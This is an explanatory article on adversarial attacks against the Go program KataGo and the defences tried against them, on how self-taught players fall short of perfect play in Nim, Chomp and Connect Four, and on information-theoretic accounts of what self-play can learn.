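The researchers used the ninth adversary to test the final network, and KataGo did not practise against it. They also trained two new adversaries against that network, without using any of the intermediate versions. One started from the early version that had led to the gift attack, and the other from the original cyclic adversary.

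| Adversary | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits | Computation, as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth in the series | not given | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Fresh, from the early version | 81% | 4% | not given | 5% |
| Fresh, from the cyclic adversary | 91% | 5% | not given | 9% |

All three again won by capturing rings. The ninth adversary kept the group inside the ring very small. The first fresh adversary scattered stones that KataGo could have captured on the next move and drew KataGo into forming a long ring with narrow gaps. It then threatened to cut the ring at one gap. KataGo filled the gap and lost the whole ring, although capturing any of several loose stones would have saved it. This adversary won 13 per cent of its games even without search, so it was not winning simply by looking further ahead.

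The nine rounds did make KataGo harder to attack when it searched more. The original adversary had learned to beat an undefended network with little search, and then the same network with a great deal. The two fresh adversaries won easily at 512 visits but stopped making progress at higher visits. The ninth adversary's results show that winning attacks still existed there, so the fresh adversaries' low figures may only mean that training failed to find them. The original adversary had also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly improved, and Tseng and colleagues could not predict whether further training would have produced the same jump here.

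Attacking took far more computation than defending. Over the nine rounds, KataGo's training took 282 GPU-days and the adversaries' took 5,114, about 18 times as much. To save computation, the team stopped training some of the later adversaries before they had a strong attack, which left KataGo with less to learn from. The difference in computation doesn't necessarily give the defender an advantage, because the attacker needs only one attack that works. The ninth adversary's last round took 1,005 GPU-days, less than 4 per cent of the 28,296 that had gone into its victim, including the training of the adversaries the victim learned from.

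The defence also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the starting network beat the final one in 66 per cent of games. KataGo had to learn to defend against each kind of ring separately, whereas a person who knows how to beat one of these attacks would almost certainly know how to beat the others, because the differences hardly affect the right reply.

Different defences also leave some of the same weaknesses. The ninth adversary had never trained against the December 2023 network, which had practised on Wu's positions, but it still won 36 per cent of games against that network at 4,096 visits.

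### A network without convolutions

All the Go programs known to be vulnerable probably used *convolutional* networks, which are built from small local pattern detectors. Wu had suspected that this design caused the mistake. For their third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional part of KataGo with a *vision transformer*.

The transformer divides the board, padded from 19 lines to 20, into 100 squares of two points by two. In every layer, each square can draw on information from any other, so distant parts of a ring can influence each other directly rather than through the stones between them. KataGo's whole-board layers, by contrast, provide only averages and maxima.

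The researchers trained the transformer from scratch, using only games that transformers played against themselves. They began with four layers, moved to eight and then 16, and trained each larger network on the smaller ones' games before it began its own self-play. The whole run took 563 GPU-days. The resulting transformer was weaker than a convolutional network using the same computation per move. With 32,768 visits, however, it had an estimated Elo rating of 3,863, close to the highest human rating on record, 3,877. With 65,536 visits, the estimate was 3,974.

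It also won two of three games against professionals. Its one defeat came after Ryan Li opened with the flying dagger, a complicated corner sequence that Wu had added to KataGo's training by hand. Li's early advantage came from several mistakes the transformer made in that corner, according to KataGo's analysis in *Vision transformer*, another page on the project's website. The transformer had trained by self-play without those positions, and had apparently developed a weakness that people had already corrected in KataGo. In the rematch, Li agreed to avoid the sequence and lost.

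The cyclic weakness came back too. Without further training, the original adversary won 2.5 per cent of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After 409 more GPU-days of training, it won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits. By the team's own standard, this attack took a lot of compute. The extra training alone used nearly three-quarters as much compute as training the transformer, and all of the adversary's training together used almost five times as much. But the transformer had received very little training compared with KataGo, so these ratios are weak evidence of how much compute an attack on a larger transformer would need.

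The team also trained a small convolutional network the same way, to check whether the new adversary had found a flaw that exists only in transformers. The adversary beat that network too. Both networks became vulnerable early in training, and they lost more often to the adversaries as they got stronger at ordinary Go.

The transformer was still highly vulnerable on a 13×13 board, where rings are shorter, which is evidence against the idea that its 16 layers are too few to follow a large ring. The researchers also built an 11×11 position by hand in which Black is winning but has to deal with a ring. With 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9 per cent chance of winning on average. When the researchers changed one stone to break the ring, its estimate fell to 1.7 per cent, correctly favouring Black. With 2,048 visits, it judged the original position correctly too.

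### Explanations of the weakness

Wu proposed that KataGo had learned a local rule for judging whether groups are alive, and that convolutional networks learn such rules easily. The transformer result weakens the second claim. It shows that a program can have the weakness without convolutions, and Tseng's team concludes on the project's website that this rules out convolution as the root cause. But convolutions may still make the weakness worse. The small convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength than the transformer did. Tseng's team also mentions a network by other researchers that combines the two designs. It handled a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size, but not perfectly.

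The transformer result is much less of a problem for the local-rule idea. A transformer can compare distant stones, but nothing forces it to when judging a group. Large rings in real danger are so rare that training may teach a transformer the same shortcut. The 11×11 experiment also fits the local-rule idea, since the mistake disappeared when the ring did. But nobody has identified such a rule inside the transformer, which could be making a different mistake about the same positions.

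Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining cause. A program that plays only against an opponent with its own strength and judgement may settle on a way of judging groups that neither side tests. This would explain why Go programs from different developers, with different networks, share the weakness, and why it reappears when researchers train a new network from scratch.

However, the experiments do not demonstrate this, because every program in them was a deep network trained by self-play. The weakness could come from the self-play or from the network itself, since deep networks often fail on unusual inputs that people handle easily. Separating the two explanations would require training an equally strong network without self-play, or against a varied population of opponents, and attacking it just as hard. Tseng and colleagues suggest trying the methods behind AlphaStar or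 DeepNash, which might find such attacks during training and remove them.

Over the nine rounds, KataGo learned to defend the rings it met, but what it learned did not carry over well to slightly different ones. This counts against the simplest self-play explanation, that KataGo's only problem was an opponent that never attacked rings. If that were so, training against an opponent that attacked them in 18 per cent of its games should have solved it. The failure looks more like a problem with how the network generalises.

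However, each round trained KataGo against one adversary with a narrow style, so even nine rounds gave it little variety. The defensive training was also only about 1.3 per cent as long as the network's original training. A network trained against many kinds of ring attack from the beginning might learn a better rule. It seems most likely that self-play leaves the mistake unpunished and that the network's poor generalisation makes it hard to repair, but the experiments support the second claim better than the first.

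### KataGo since 2024

The May 2024 network is the latest official KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked. KataGo began releasing a larger, stronger type of network that same month, but the team would have had to rebuild part of its own software to test it. The public run has continued since then, and in April 2026 KataGo's training site announced another large network, made with the company ZhiziGo, which now has the highest reliable rating on the site.

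These ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so they do not measure resistance to adversaries. The site includes a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but the ratings may still be slightly inflated, according to the site.

KataGo has also released transformer networks. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, says in its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that they give significantly stronger analysis at essentially the same speed. That is a better result than Tseng and colleagues got with their transformer, which was weaker than convolutional networks for the same computation. But Tseng and colleagues' experiment gives no reason to expect that switching to transformers has removed KataGo's cyclic weakness.

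Nobody seems to have published a newly trained attack on KataGo's transformers or on its large networks from 2025 and 2026, so how well they would resist one is unknown. Wu's added positions have worked well against known attacks, but each time researchers trained a new adversary against a defended network, they found another way to win. A new attack would probably succeed too.

In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one, according to a South Korean press report (권, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*). This defeat does not settle the matter, because the conditions favored Shin. He started with a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points. He also had five hours per game plus extra time, while KataGo had only 20 seconds per move and could not think during his turns, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 (2026, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*).

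In the second game, Shin chose the flying dagger because it fills a large area early and leaves less room for the opponent to catch up. Shin then protected the lead and won by four and a half points. This was ordinary Go with a head start, which suggests KataGo is still well ahead of the best humans in that kind of game.

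## Nim, Chomp and Connect Four: strong play measured against perfect play

Nobody knows the best move in most Go positions, so researchers find KataGo's mistakes only when an opponent or a longer search exposes them. In some smaller games, researchers can use a solver to grade a self-taught player move by move.

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) grades players against perfect play, which it distinguishes from superhuman play. A player is superhuman if it does better than people or strong programs, and perfect if it chooses a best move in every legal position. A superhuman player can make many mistakes as long as its opponents don't punish them.

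### Nim and its solution

Nim starts with several heaps of counters. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Nim is an *impartial game*, meaning both players have the same moves available in any position. Chess is not impartial, because each player moves only pieces of one colour.

To find out who is winning, write the heap sizes in binary and add them without carrying. Each digit of the result is 1 if its column contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. This result is the *nim-sum*. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

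- 3 = 011
- 4 = 100
- 5 = 101
- nim-sum = 010, or 2

The player to move can force a win whenever the nim-sum is not zero. Here the only winning move takes two counters from the heap of 3. That leaves 1, 4 and 5 (001, 100 and 101), whose nim-sum is 0. Getting to zero by changing another heap would mean increasing the 4 to 6 or the 5 to 7, but players can only remove counters.

The rule works because each move changes exactly one heap. A move from a nim-sum of zero therefore leaves a nonzero sum, and the other player can always restore it to zero. The empty board has a nim-sum of zero, so the player who keeps restoring zero takes the last counter.

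### Self-play on five, six and seven heaps

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim. The journal *Machine Learning* has since published the work, according to Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026). The smallest board had heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, and the larger boards added a heap of 11 and then one of 13. Zhou and Riis used the nim-sum to check whether the network gave won positions a positive value and lost positions a negative one.

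| Heaps | Possible positions | Simulations per move | Positions the value network judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | about 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | about 50% |

In seven-heap Nim, the value network predicted the winner no better than chance, and the policy's top-rated move was hardly more likely to be right than a random one. Yet the program's Elo rating against its own earlier versions rose for about 420 rounds of training before levelling off, so anyone who looked only at the ratings would have thought it was learning the game.

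Zhou and Riis therefore distinguish a *champion* from an *expert*. A champion gets the best possible result against any opponent from the standard starting position. An expert plays an optimal move in every position that can arise. They illustrate the difference with a board that has one heap of 2 and many heaps of 1. With 100 single counters, the first player wins by removing the whole heap of 2, because every later move takes one counter and the first player takes the last. A champion only has to remember that opening move. But if the players start by removing single counters, whether to take one or both counters from the heap of 2 depends on whether the number of single counters left is odd or even, and an expert has to get this right every time.

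Zhou and Riis use Elo to measure how close a program is to a champion, but a program with a high rating may still not be one. KataGo is superhuman, but it is not a champion in their sense because its adversaries beat it from the empty board.

### Why learning part of the rule doesn't help

A count's *parity* is whether it is odd or even, and each digit of the nim-sum is the parity of one column. Suppose a board has ten heaps, each equally likely to hold one counter or none. A network that counts nine heaps correctly but ignores the tenth will name the winner half the time, no better than guessing. Its predictions don't improve until it counts every heap, so training has no partial success to build on.

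Partial information is more useful in Go. Someone who sees only half the board can usually guess the winner with better than even odds, and each pattern a network learns makes its predictions a little more accurate.

Zhou and Riis ran two further experiments to check that parity was the problem. In one, they replaced the network with a table that stored a separate policy and value for each position in five-heap Nim. The table's policy reached about 80 per cent accuracy, roughly twice the network's. This suggests that the way the network generalised between positions made its policy less accurate. But the table's values were no better than the network's, so the experiment doesn't show the same for values. Since a table can represent perfect play, its remaining errors must come from the training.

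In the other experiment, each player could take counters only from certain heaps. The program learned to play this version well within ten rounds, but the best strategy is always to take one counter, which is far simpler than almost any rule for a real game. The result shows that the code worked but is weak evidence that parity in particular causes the difficulty.

Parity also matters in some chess endings, where a player wins by leaving the opponent to move at the wrong moment. Zhou and Riis tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that uses AlphaZero's method, on a position built to imitate a small game of Nim. Its policy assigned a probability of 50.4 per cent to a losing pawn move and 20.7 per cent to the winning one. The search corrected this after only a few positions, because the value network evaluated the winning move correctly.

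### Showing the network the previous position

*Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks* (Riis, 2024) proposes giving the network recent positions as well as the current one. An earlier position can make the calculation much easier, even though the current heaps contain all the information needed to play Nim perfectly.

Suppose a player has just left heaps of 1, 4 and 5, with a nim-sum of 0, and the opponent takes one counter from the heap of 5. In binary, that heap changes from 101 to 100, a difference of 001, so the nim-sum is now 1. The player can return it to 0 by making a move with the same binary difference, which here means taking the heap of 1 and leaving 4 and 4. The network can find the new nim-sum by comparing the changed heap with its previous size, however many other heaps there are.

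Riis proves that, as the number of heaps grows, a network with a fixed number of layers and weights of limited precision cannot master Nim from the current position alone unless it becomes impractically large. This limit does not apply when the network is given two positions. The proof doesn't explain the failure on seven heaps, because a modest network could play a board that small perfectly if training found the right weights.

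In a revised version of the paper, Riis tested the idea on 20 heaps of up to 15 counters. A network that saw only the current position found a winning move in about 8 per cent of test positions, close to the rate for random legal moves. A network of the same design that also saw the previous position did so in more than 99.9 per cent. Both networks trained on a million examples with every correct answer marked. In every example the opponent had just moved from a nim-sum of zero, so the shortcut always worked. A program learning by self-play would have to discover the shortcut from wins and losses, and Riis leaves open whether it could.

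### Chomp and Connect Four

Kong and colleagues tested the same idea in Chomp, another impartial game. Players take turns choosing a square from a rectangular grid, and each choice removes that square and everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the top-left square loses.

The first player can always win Chomp on a board with more than one square. Suppose the first player takes only the bottom-right square and the second player has a winning reply. That reply would have removed the bottom-right square anyway, so the first player could have opened with it. This proves that a winning first move exists without identifying it.

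On a square Chomp board, the first player can win with a simple strategy. They take the square diagonally next to the top-left corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then copy each of the opponent's moves in the row onto the column, or vice versa. In sample games, plain AlphaZero played this way on 9×9 and 10×10 boards but failed on 9×10, which is smaller than 10×10. The difficulty therefore comes from the lack of a simple copying rule, not the size of the board.

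In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four of their own. With perfect play the first player wins, but only by starting in the centre column.

Kong and colleagues compared plain AlphaZero with two variants. One, used only for Chomp, also took earlier positions as input, three in all. The other used the solver's labels in an extra loss term, which trained the policy towards the best moves in any stored position where the solver had identified them. The search and the value targets stayed the same. Each figure below covers 60 games that a program played against itself, from three training runs. The last column gives results for positions reached by random moves.

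| Game | Version | Moves matching the solver | Games without a mistake | Random positions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp 9×10 | plain | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 17 of 34 |
| | three positions | 48.3% | 0 of 60 | 6 of 34 |
| | solver labels | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp 10×11 | plain | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 35 |
| | three positions | 46.3% | 0 of 60 | 10 of 35 |
| | solver labels | 100% | 60 of 60 | 29 of 35 |
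| Connect Four | plain | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 33 of 56 |
| | solver labels | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 43 of 56 |

Earlier positions did not help in Chomp. Kong and colleagues point out that a move in Nim changes one heap, whereas a move in Chomp can remove squares from many rows at once, so comparing two boards doesn't reveal a simple reply.

The grading is stricter in Connect Four than in Chomp. The Connect Four solver ranks quick wins above slow ones and slow losses above quick ones, so a move that wins a turn later than necessary counts as a mistake. In one sample game by plain AlphaZero, eight of the 39 moves differed from the solver's choices, but only five changed the result under perfect play. The other three made a win slower or a loss quicker.

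A Connect Four game also gives a player more chances to make a mistake, with about 36 graded moves on average. A perfect game of Chomp has about 13, because every move by the losing player loses and the solver grades only the winner's moves. If mistakes were independent, a player that was right 84.9 per cent of the time would get through 13 moves without a mistake in about 12 per cent of games, and 36 moves in about 0.3 per cent. To play half its Connect Four games perfectly, it would have to match the solver on about 98 per cent of moves.

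### How a poor estimate spoils the next round of training

AlphaZero's method relies on the search finding better moves than the network suggests, which did not happen in seven-heap Nim. In the starting position, Zhou and Riis's trained network gave nearly equal probabilities to all 49 moves and values close to zero to the positions that followed. If all the values are the same, the search compares moves only by their bonuses, which are proportional to P/(1 + N), and its visits end up roughly proportional to the network's probabilities. Those visits are the next training target for the policy, so the network learns to reproduce the probabilities it already gives. The starting position had three winning moves, and the search had not settled on any of them after more than 4 million simulations, over six times the number of positions in the game.

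A confident mistake can be just as persistent. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of 9. The five-heap network gave taking eight a probability of 97.4 per cent, and only about nine of 4.2 million simulations went through the winning move. The value network correctly rated taking eight as a losing move, but it presumably misjudged the position after the winning move, because otherwise the search would have kept returning to that move.

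Wrong moves also produce wrong value targets, since the program learns values from the results of its games. Riis considers a simplified case where each move goes wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, and each error reverses the result. After L moves, the result is correct with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^L. If the chance of error is 1 per cent per move, this probability is 68 per cent after 50 moves and 51 per cent after 200. Real mistakes aren't independent, but the result of a long game between imperfect players is clearly weak evidence of who was winning at the start.

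Kong and colleagues looked for such errors in their own games. In plain AlphaZero's Connect Four games, the player to move went on to win from 117 (14 per cent) of the 814 positions that the solver rated as lost. The figure for 10×11 Chomp was only 4 per cent, but this count leaves out won positions that the player went on to lose. In their sample 10×11 game, the first player missed wins on each of its first two moves and lost. If that had been a training game, the program would have stored both positions as losses. These wrong labels would have been at the start of the game, where the program most needed to improve, while all the later positions would have been labelled correctly.

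### What the solver's labels changed

On 10×11 Chomp, the labels broke this cycle. Better policy targets led to better moves, so the games ended with the correct winner, which made the value targets correct too. In the 60 test games, nobody won from a lost position. The network, the search and the number of training games were the same as for plain AlphaZero, so all three were large enough for perfect play from the starting position, but plain self-play lacked good enough training targets.

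However, the labels came from outside the self-play loop. A solver can calculate them from the rules alone, but only for games small enough to solve, and Go is too large. The experiment shows that the weakness lies in plain self-play, but it doesn't provide a remedy for larger games.

The labels also didn't make the program an expert. On 10×11 Chomp, it played all 60 games perfectly but gave a wrong answer in six of 35 random positions. On 9×10, it answered all 34 random positions correctly but made a mistake in 26 of 60 games. With so few random positions, the 9×10 result could partly be luck, but together the results show that a perfect score on one test doesn't guarantee a perfect score on the other.

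In Connect Four, the labels delayed the average first mistake from about the second move to about the sixth, but players still won from 17 per cent of lost positions. Kong and colleagues suggest that Connect Four is harder than Chomp because the right move may depend on play many moves ahead, while a good move in Chomp often removes much of the board and simplifies what is left.

### Whether larger runs would close the gap

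Kong and colleagues ran small experiments, training on 14,000 games per run in Connect Four and 7,000 in Chomp, whereas AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess. Their plain Connect Four player often failed to open in the centre column, which many casual players know to do. It was far from perfect and probably not superhuman, so its mistakes are weak evidence of what a superhuman player would still get wrong.

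Zhou and Riis's network was also small, with one main layer of 128 units, and it read the heaps in order even though their order doesn't matter in Nim. They say they wanted to diagnose the difficulty, not to prove that AlphaZero's method can't master the game. A larger network, or one that ignores the order of the heaps, might do better.

More computation closes the gap between strong and perfect play in some games. With enough training, Jones's Hex players matched a perfect program on boards up to 9×9. But heavily trained programs can still make serious mistakes. Zhou and Riis describe a chess position in which a highly trained version of Leela Chess Zero searched more than a million positions and missed a forced checkmate in five moves. A conventional alpha-beta search would typically find that checkmate almost at once.

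Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026) tested AlphaZero more thoroughly on Connect Four in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*. They trained it with 2.4 million training updates per run and up to 512 simulations per move, then played it against a perfect solver from 406 openings. They counted a game as a failure if AlphaZero got a worse result than the opening allowed, so slow wins did not count as failures. More search during training made its value estimates more accurate, but it still made mistakes at every search budget they tested.

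Boige and colleagues also trained a simpler program that uses game results as value targets only at the very end of a game. For any other position, the target is the best of the network's estimates of the positions reached by each legal move. If a player in a won position blunders ten moves later and loses, AlphaZero stores the won position as a loss. The simpler method stores the estimate after the best next move, which the later blunder doesn't affect.

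This method learned more accurate values than AlphaZero in Connect Four and 7×7 Hex. When Boige and colleagues used those values in AlphaZero's search without changing its policy or number of simulations, AlphaZero made fewer mistakes in both games. This is direct evidence that inaccurate values cause some of AlphaZero's errors. It also shows that self-play can reduce those errors without a solver's labels.

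The simpler program played almost as well as AlphaZero in Connect Four while looking only one move ahead. Counting a win as +1 and a loss as −1, it averaged −0.09 against AlphaZero with 512 simulations, and in Hex it averaged +0.38. In Othello and 9×9 Go, it was weaker than MiniZero, an existing AlphaZero-style program with 200 simulations per move, but MiniZero became stronger when it used the simpler program's values instead of its own. Boige and colleagues have not tried the method on chess or full-size Go, where they could not use a solver to count the remaining mistakes.

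## Where the information in a self-taught player comes from

The solver's labels that led to perfect play in Chomp follow from the game's rules, so in one sense they added nothing the program did not already have. The same is true of everything AlphaZero learned about chess, since the rules determine the value of every position before training begins. Exact results in information theory limit what processing can add to its inputs, and they seem to rule out AlphaZero's skill.

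### What processing cannot add

Suppose a camera takes a blurred photograph X of a number plate W, and software turns it into a sharper picture Y. The *data-processing inequality* is

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

Here I is *mutual information*, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The sharper picture may be easier to read, but it contains no more information about the plate than the photograph did.

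The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a file x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. If a program f turns x into f(x), then K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c, where the constant c does not depend on x. So even a very long file has a short description if a short program can produce it from a short input.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that these measures fit AlphaZero badly. The rules of chess take up a few hundred bytes, and the training algorithm is also a short program. Training uses random numbers, but a standard generator can produce them from a short seed. The finished network can therefore be described briefly as the output of that program run with that seed. Yet it has tens of millions of weights. At four bytes each, 20 million weights take up 80 megabytes, more than 100,000 times as much space as the rules.

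The inequality holds trivially for AlphaZero, because mutual information treats anyone who knows the rules as already knowing everything that follows from them. By that standard, a person who has just read the rules of chess has no uncertainty about whether White can force a win. No real player knows all these consequences, so a useful measure has to account for how much computation a learner can do.

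### Structure that a limited learner can extract

Finzi and colleagues propose such a measure and call it *epiplexity*, short for epistemic complexity. Take some data X and a time limit T. Among all programs P that run within the limit and assign probabilities to possible data, find the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to specify the data given the program's predictions. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity of the data and the second is its *time-bounded entropy*, the part that still looks random to this learner.

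For example, suppose program A is 100 bits long and leaves 1,000 bits unexplained, while program B is 400 bits long and leaves 500. B has the lower total, 900 bits against 1,100, so the epiplexity is B's length, 400 bits. Now suppose program C is only 150 bits long and also leaves 500 bits unexplained, but takes a thousand times as long to run. The epiplexity is still 400 bits for a learner without enough compute to run C, but it falls to 150 for a learner with enough, because C then has the lowest total.

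Coin flips have very low epiplexity because no program predicts them better than a short one that assigns every sequence the same probability. A repeating pattern also has low epiplexity, because a short program predicts all of it. Data has high epiplexity only if its regularities take a long program to capture.

By this measure, running a fixed program can create structure. Finzi and colleagues show this with a row of 64 cells, each either on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own state and that of its two neighbours. They gave language models the starting row and trained them to predict the row 48 steps later. With rule 15, the models soon predicted perfectly and had little to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress. With rule 54, they kept improving with more computation and absorbed a large amount of structure. All three rules are equally short and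 take the same computation to run, so the amount of computation doesn't determine how much learnable structure a rule produces.

In an appendix, Finzi and colleagues apply the idea to chess. *Minimax* is the procedure that tries every move, every reply and so on to the end of the game, assuming each side always picks its best option. It plays perfectly, and a short program can carry it out. But chess has roughly 10^47 positions, and a computer that examined a billion billion of them every second would need about 3 × 10^21 years. Finzi and colleagues conclude that the best strategy contains little information if computation is unlimited. With limited computation, a player needs something much longer than the minimax program, and AlphaZero uses computation during training to produce it.

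A third program falls between these two. It contains only AlphaZero's training code and the rules, and it trains a network from scratch before its first move.

| Program | What it contains | Time before its first move |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax | the rules and a few more lines | far longer than the age of the universe |
| Train AlphaZero, then play | the rules and the training code | nine hours on 5,000 chips |
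| Trained AlphaZero | the rules, the search and tens of millions of weights | about 40 milliseconds |

Minimax plays better than the long program and the training program, which play equally well. The long program differs from the training program only in that its training was done in advance. By the definition of epiplexity, its weights therefore count as information only for someone who doesn't have enough compute to repeat the training.

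Finzi and colleagues did not measure the epiplexity of AlphaZero's games, so their account of chess rests on analogy. The closest experiment uses rule 54 again, this time over 64 steps. Models that predicted the final row directly learned more structure as their computation grew. Models that first wrote out every fourth row did worse up to a certain compute budget, then suddenly did better, with far less learned structure. They had probably found the short rule and now had enough computation to apply it repeatedly. A chess learner with enough computation could likewise discard its knowledge and use minimax instead, but nobody will ever have that much computation.

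Researchers measured epiplexity, the structure that a learner with limited computation can absorb from data, in human chess games from the website Lichess. One set of models read the moves first and then the final position. Another read the final position first, and so had to work out which moves could have led to it. The order makes no difference to a learner with unlimited computation, but the second task is harder, and the models trained on it absorbed more structure. After further training, they were clearly better at judging which side was ahead, though no better at chess puzzles. The structure a learner absorbs from a game therefore depends on the computation that the task requires.

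Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure there is, not how useful it is. Whatever KataGo's network has learned that makes it misevaluate rings of stones presumably counts towards the total, just like what it has learned about ladders.

### When a loop is closed

Computation can explain how a network comes to contain so much information, but not why its play improves, since a program could run for just as long absorbing structure that made it worse. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) addresses the question of improvement, and mainly argues against the idea that a language model will keep improving if it trains on its own text.

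Suppose a model produces examples with probabilities Q, and a successor with probabilities R trains to predict them. Its average loss is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) is the entropy of the examples, which the successor cannot change. D(Q‖R) measures how far R is from Q and is zero only when they are equal, so the best possible successor is an exact copy. In practice, the successor trains on a finite sample, which loses some of the diversity by chance. In the simplest case, where each generation consists of N samples drawn from the last, 1/N of the remaining diversity disappears per generation on average. With 100 samples, about half is gone after 69 generations.

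Zenil and colleagues call a loop closed to the extent that its examples, training targets and judgements of success come from the same model, with nothing independent to correct them. A Go program generates nearly all of its own games, but the rules and win condition are set independently of it, and its evaluation of a position does not decide who wins. They therefore hold that neither self-play nor a prover whose proofs a separate checker verifies is a counterexample to their argument.

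AlphaZero's training gets its outside judgement through the search, which applies the rules to moves and scores finished games. The policy part of the loss has the same form as the formula above, so if the program trained its policy on the network's own move probabilities, the best successor would be a copy. It trains instead on the search's visit counts, which differ from those probabilities because of the rules and scores. In seven-heap Nim, the search mostly reproduced the network's preferences, so the policy had almost nothing to learn from, even though the win condition was as independent as it is in Go. This shows that an outside judge is not sufficient for improvement, though it may be necessary.

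Another limit is that the rules decide only the games that the program plays. KataGo's training games all had correct winners, but they rarely tested its judgement of large rings of stones. The results therefore gave it outside information about the game as a whole, but very little about those positions.

Zenil and colleagues support their argument with a small experiment using 48 hidden rules, each of which generates a sequence of ones and zeros. A learner saw the first eight digits of each sequence. In each of 14 rounds, it picked a rule that fitted its evidence and then received one more digit. When these digits came from the true sequence, the learner ended up predicting 99 per cent of later digits and identified 42 of the 48 rules, compared with 53.8 per cent and one rule when they came from its own current rule. The chosen rule fitted all the evidence in both cases, so a perfect fit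 did not indicate progress.

The result is clear but almost guaranteed by the design, because a learner that receives only its own guesses has nothing to learn from. The experiment also doesn't test self-play, since the successful learner received new facts about a hidden rule, while a Go program knows the rules from the start and receives only their consequences.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, study loops in which a language model sets tasks, attempts them and sometimes marks the answers. They use epiplexity to explain why such loops often stall: the model finds little structure to learn in tasks that are too easy, and tasks that are too hard look like noise to it. In one earlier system they describe, the part that set the tasks drifted towards trivial ones, such as a function that returns its input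 unchanged. A game against an equal opponent avoids this failure because neither side gains by making the game easy for the other. Liu and colleagues also argue that a model of fixed size can absorb only so much, so its capacity has to grow along with the material. This fits KataGo, which moved to larger networks as training went on.

### Whether the two answers conflict

Finzi and colleagues say that computation can create information. Zenil and colleagues write that "no information is created" when a larger search finds a better explanation of the same data. The two claims conflict only if both groups mean the same thing by "information".

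Zenil and colleagues keep mutual information as an upper limit and define a second quantity below it, the most information that any procedure can find within a given budget. In their example, a single 1 is hidden in a row of zeros, and the learner can inspect only some of the places. With eight places, the whole row contains three bits of information about the position of the 1. A learner who inspects four places finds the 1 half the time and gains three bits. The other half of the time, the learner rules out four places and gains one bit, so the average is two bits. Inspecting more places raises the average, even though the row stays the same.

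The same reasoning applies to a game. If a position is drawn at random from a collection in which half are won for the player to move and half are lost, the position and the rules determine the result, so they contain one bit of information about it. A program that guesses at random provides none of that bit, while one that is right 90 per cent of the time, whichever side is winning, provides about 0.53 of it. Training can raise this figure towards one without any new fact about the game and without violating the data-processing inequality.

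The two accounts are therefore compatible. In both, the classical results hold and a limited learner gains from computation on fixed inputs. But their measures can move in opposite directions as the compute budget grows. Zenil and colleagues measure how much a player can find out about the right answer, which can't fall because any procedure that fit the smaller budget also fits the larger one. Epiplexity measures how long a program the player needs to do so, which can fall, as it does when the budget becomes large enough to run minimax. With unlimited computation, a player would know everything about chess using only a very short program.

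### Counting results and simulations

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its three-day run. Each game's result carries at most one bit, so all the results together carry at most 4.9 million bits, or about 0.6 megabytes. If the network had 20 million weights, that would be at most about a quarter of a bit per weight.

If games averaged 200 moves, the program chose about 980 million moves and ran about 1.6 trillion simulations. That is about 320,000 simulations for each bit of information in the game results.

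The count doesn't prove that the search contributed nearly everything and the results almost nothing. The number of simulations measures how much work was done, not how much information it produced, and many simulations repeat what others have already found. The experiment with the rows of cells also shows that a great deal of computation can produce nothing learnable.

The count also doesn't show that 4.9 million bits were too few. The rules amount to only a few thousand bits, and they are enough for a learner with unlimited computation. The rules also affect training through the search, which applies them in every simulation, as well as through the results.

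A better count would measure how much the search changed the network's predictions. Finzi and colleagues estimate the information in a trained model by adding up, over all of training, how far a teacher's predictions differ from the student's. AlphaGo Zero's search could serve as the teacher. In the earlier example, where the search reversed the network's ranking of moves A and B, the difference is about one bit. Over 980 million positions, an average of 0.005 bits would equal the total information from the game results. The real average is probably much higher, but nobody seems to have published it.

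The most direct evidence so far on the two sources is the training mistake at Facebook, where a network that learned mostly from results got stuck at amateur level.

### Whether this is recursive self-improvement

A better network makes the search stronger, and a stronger search gives the network better training targets. This feedback loop resembles *recursive self-improvement*, the idea that a machine could improve its own ability to make improvements.

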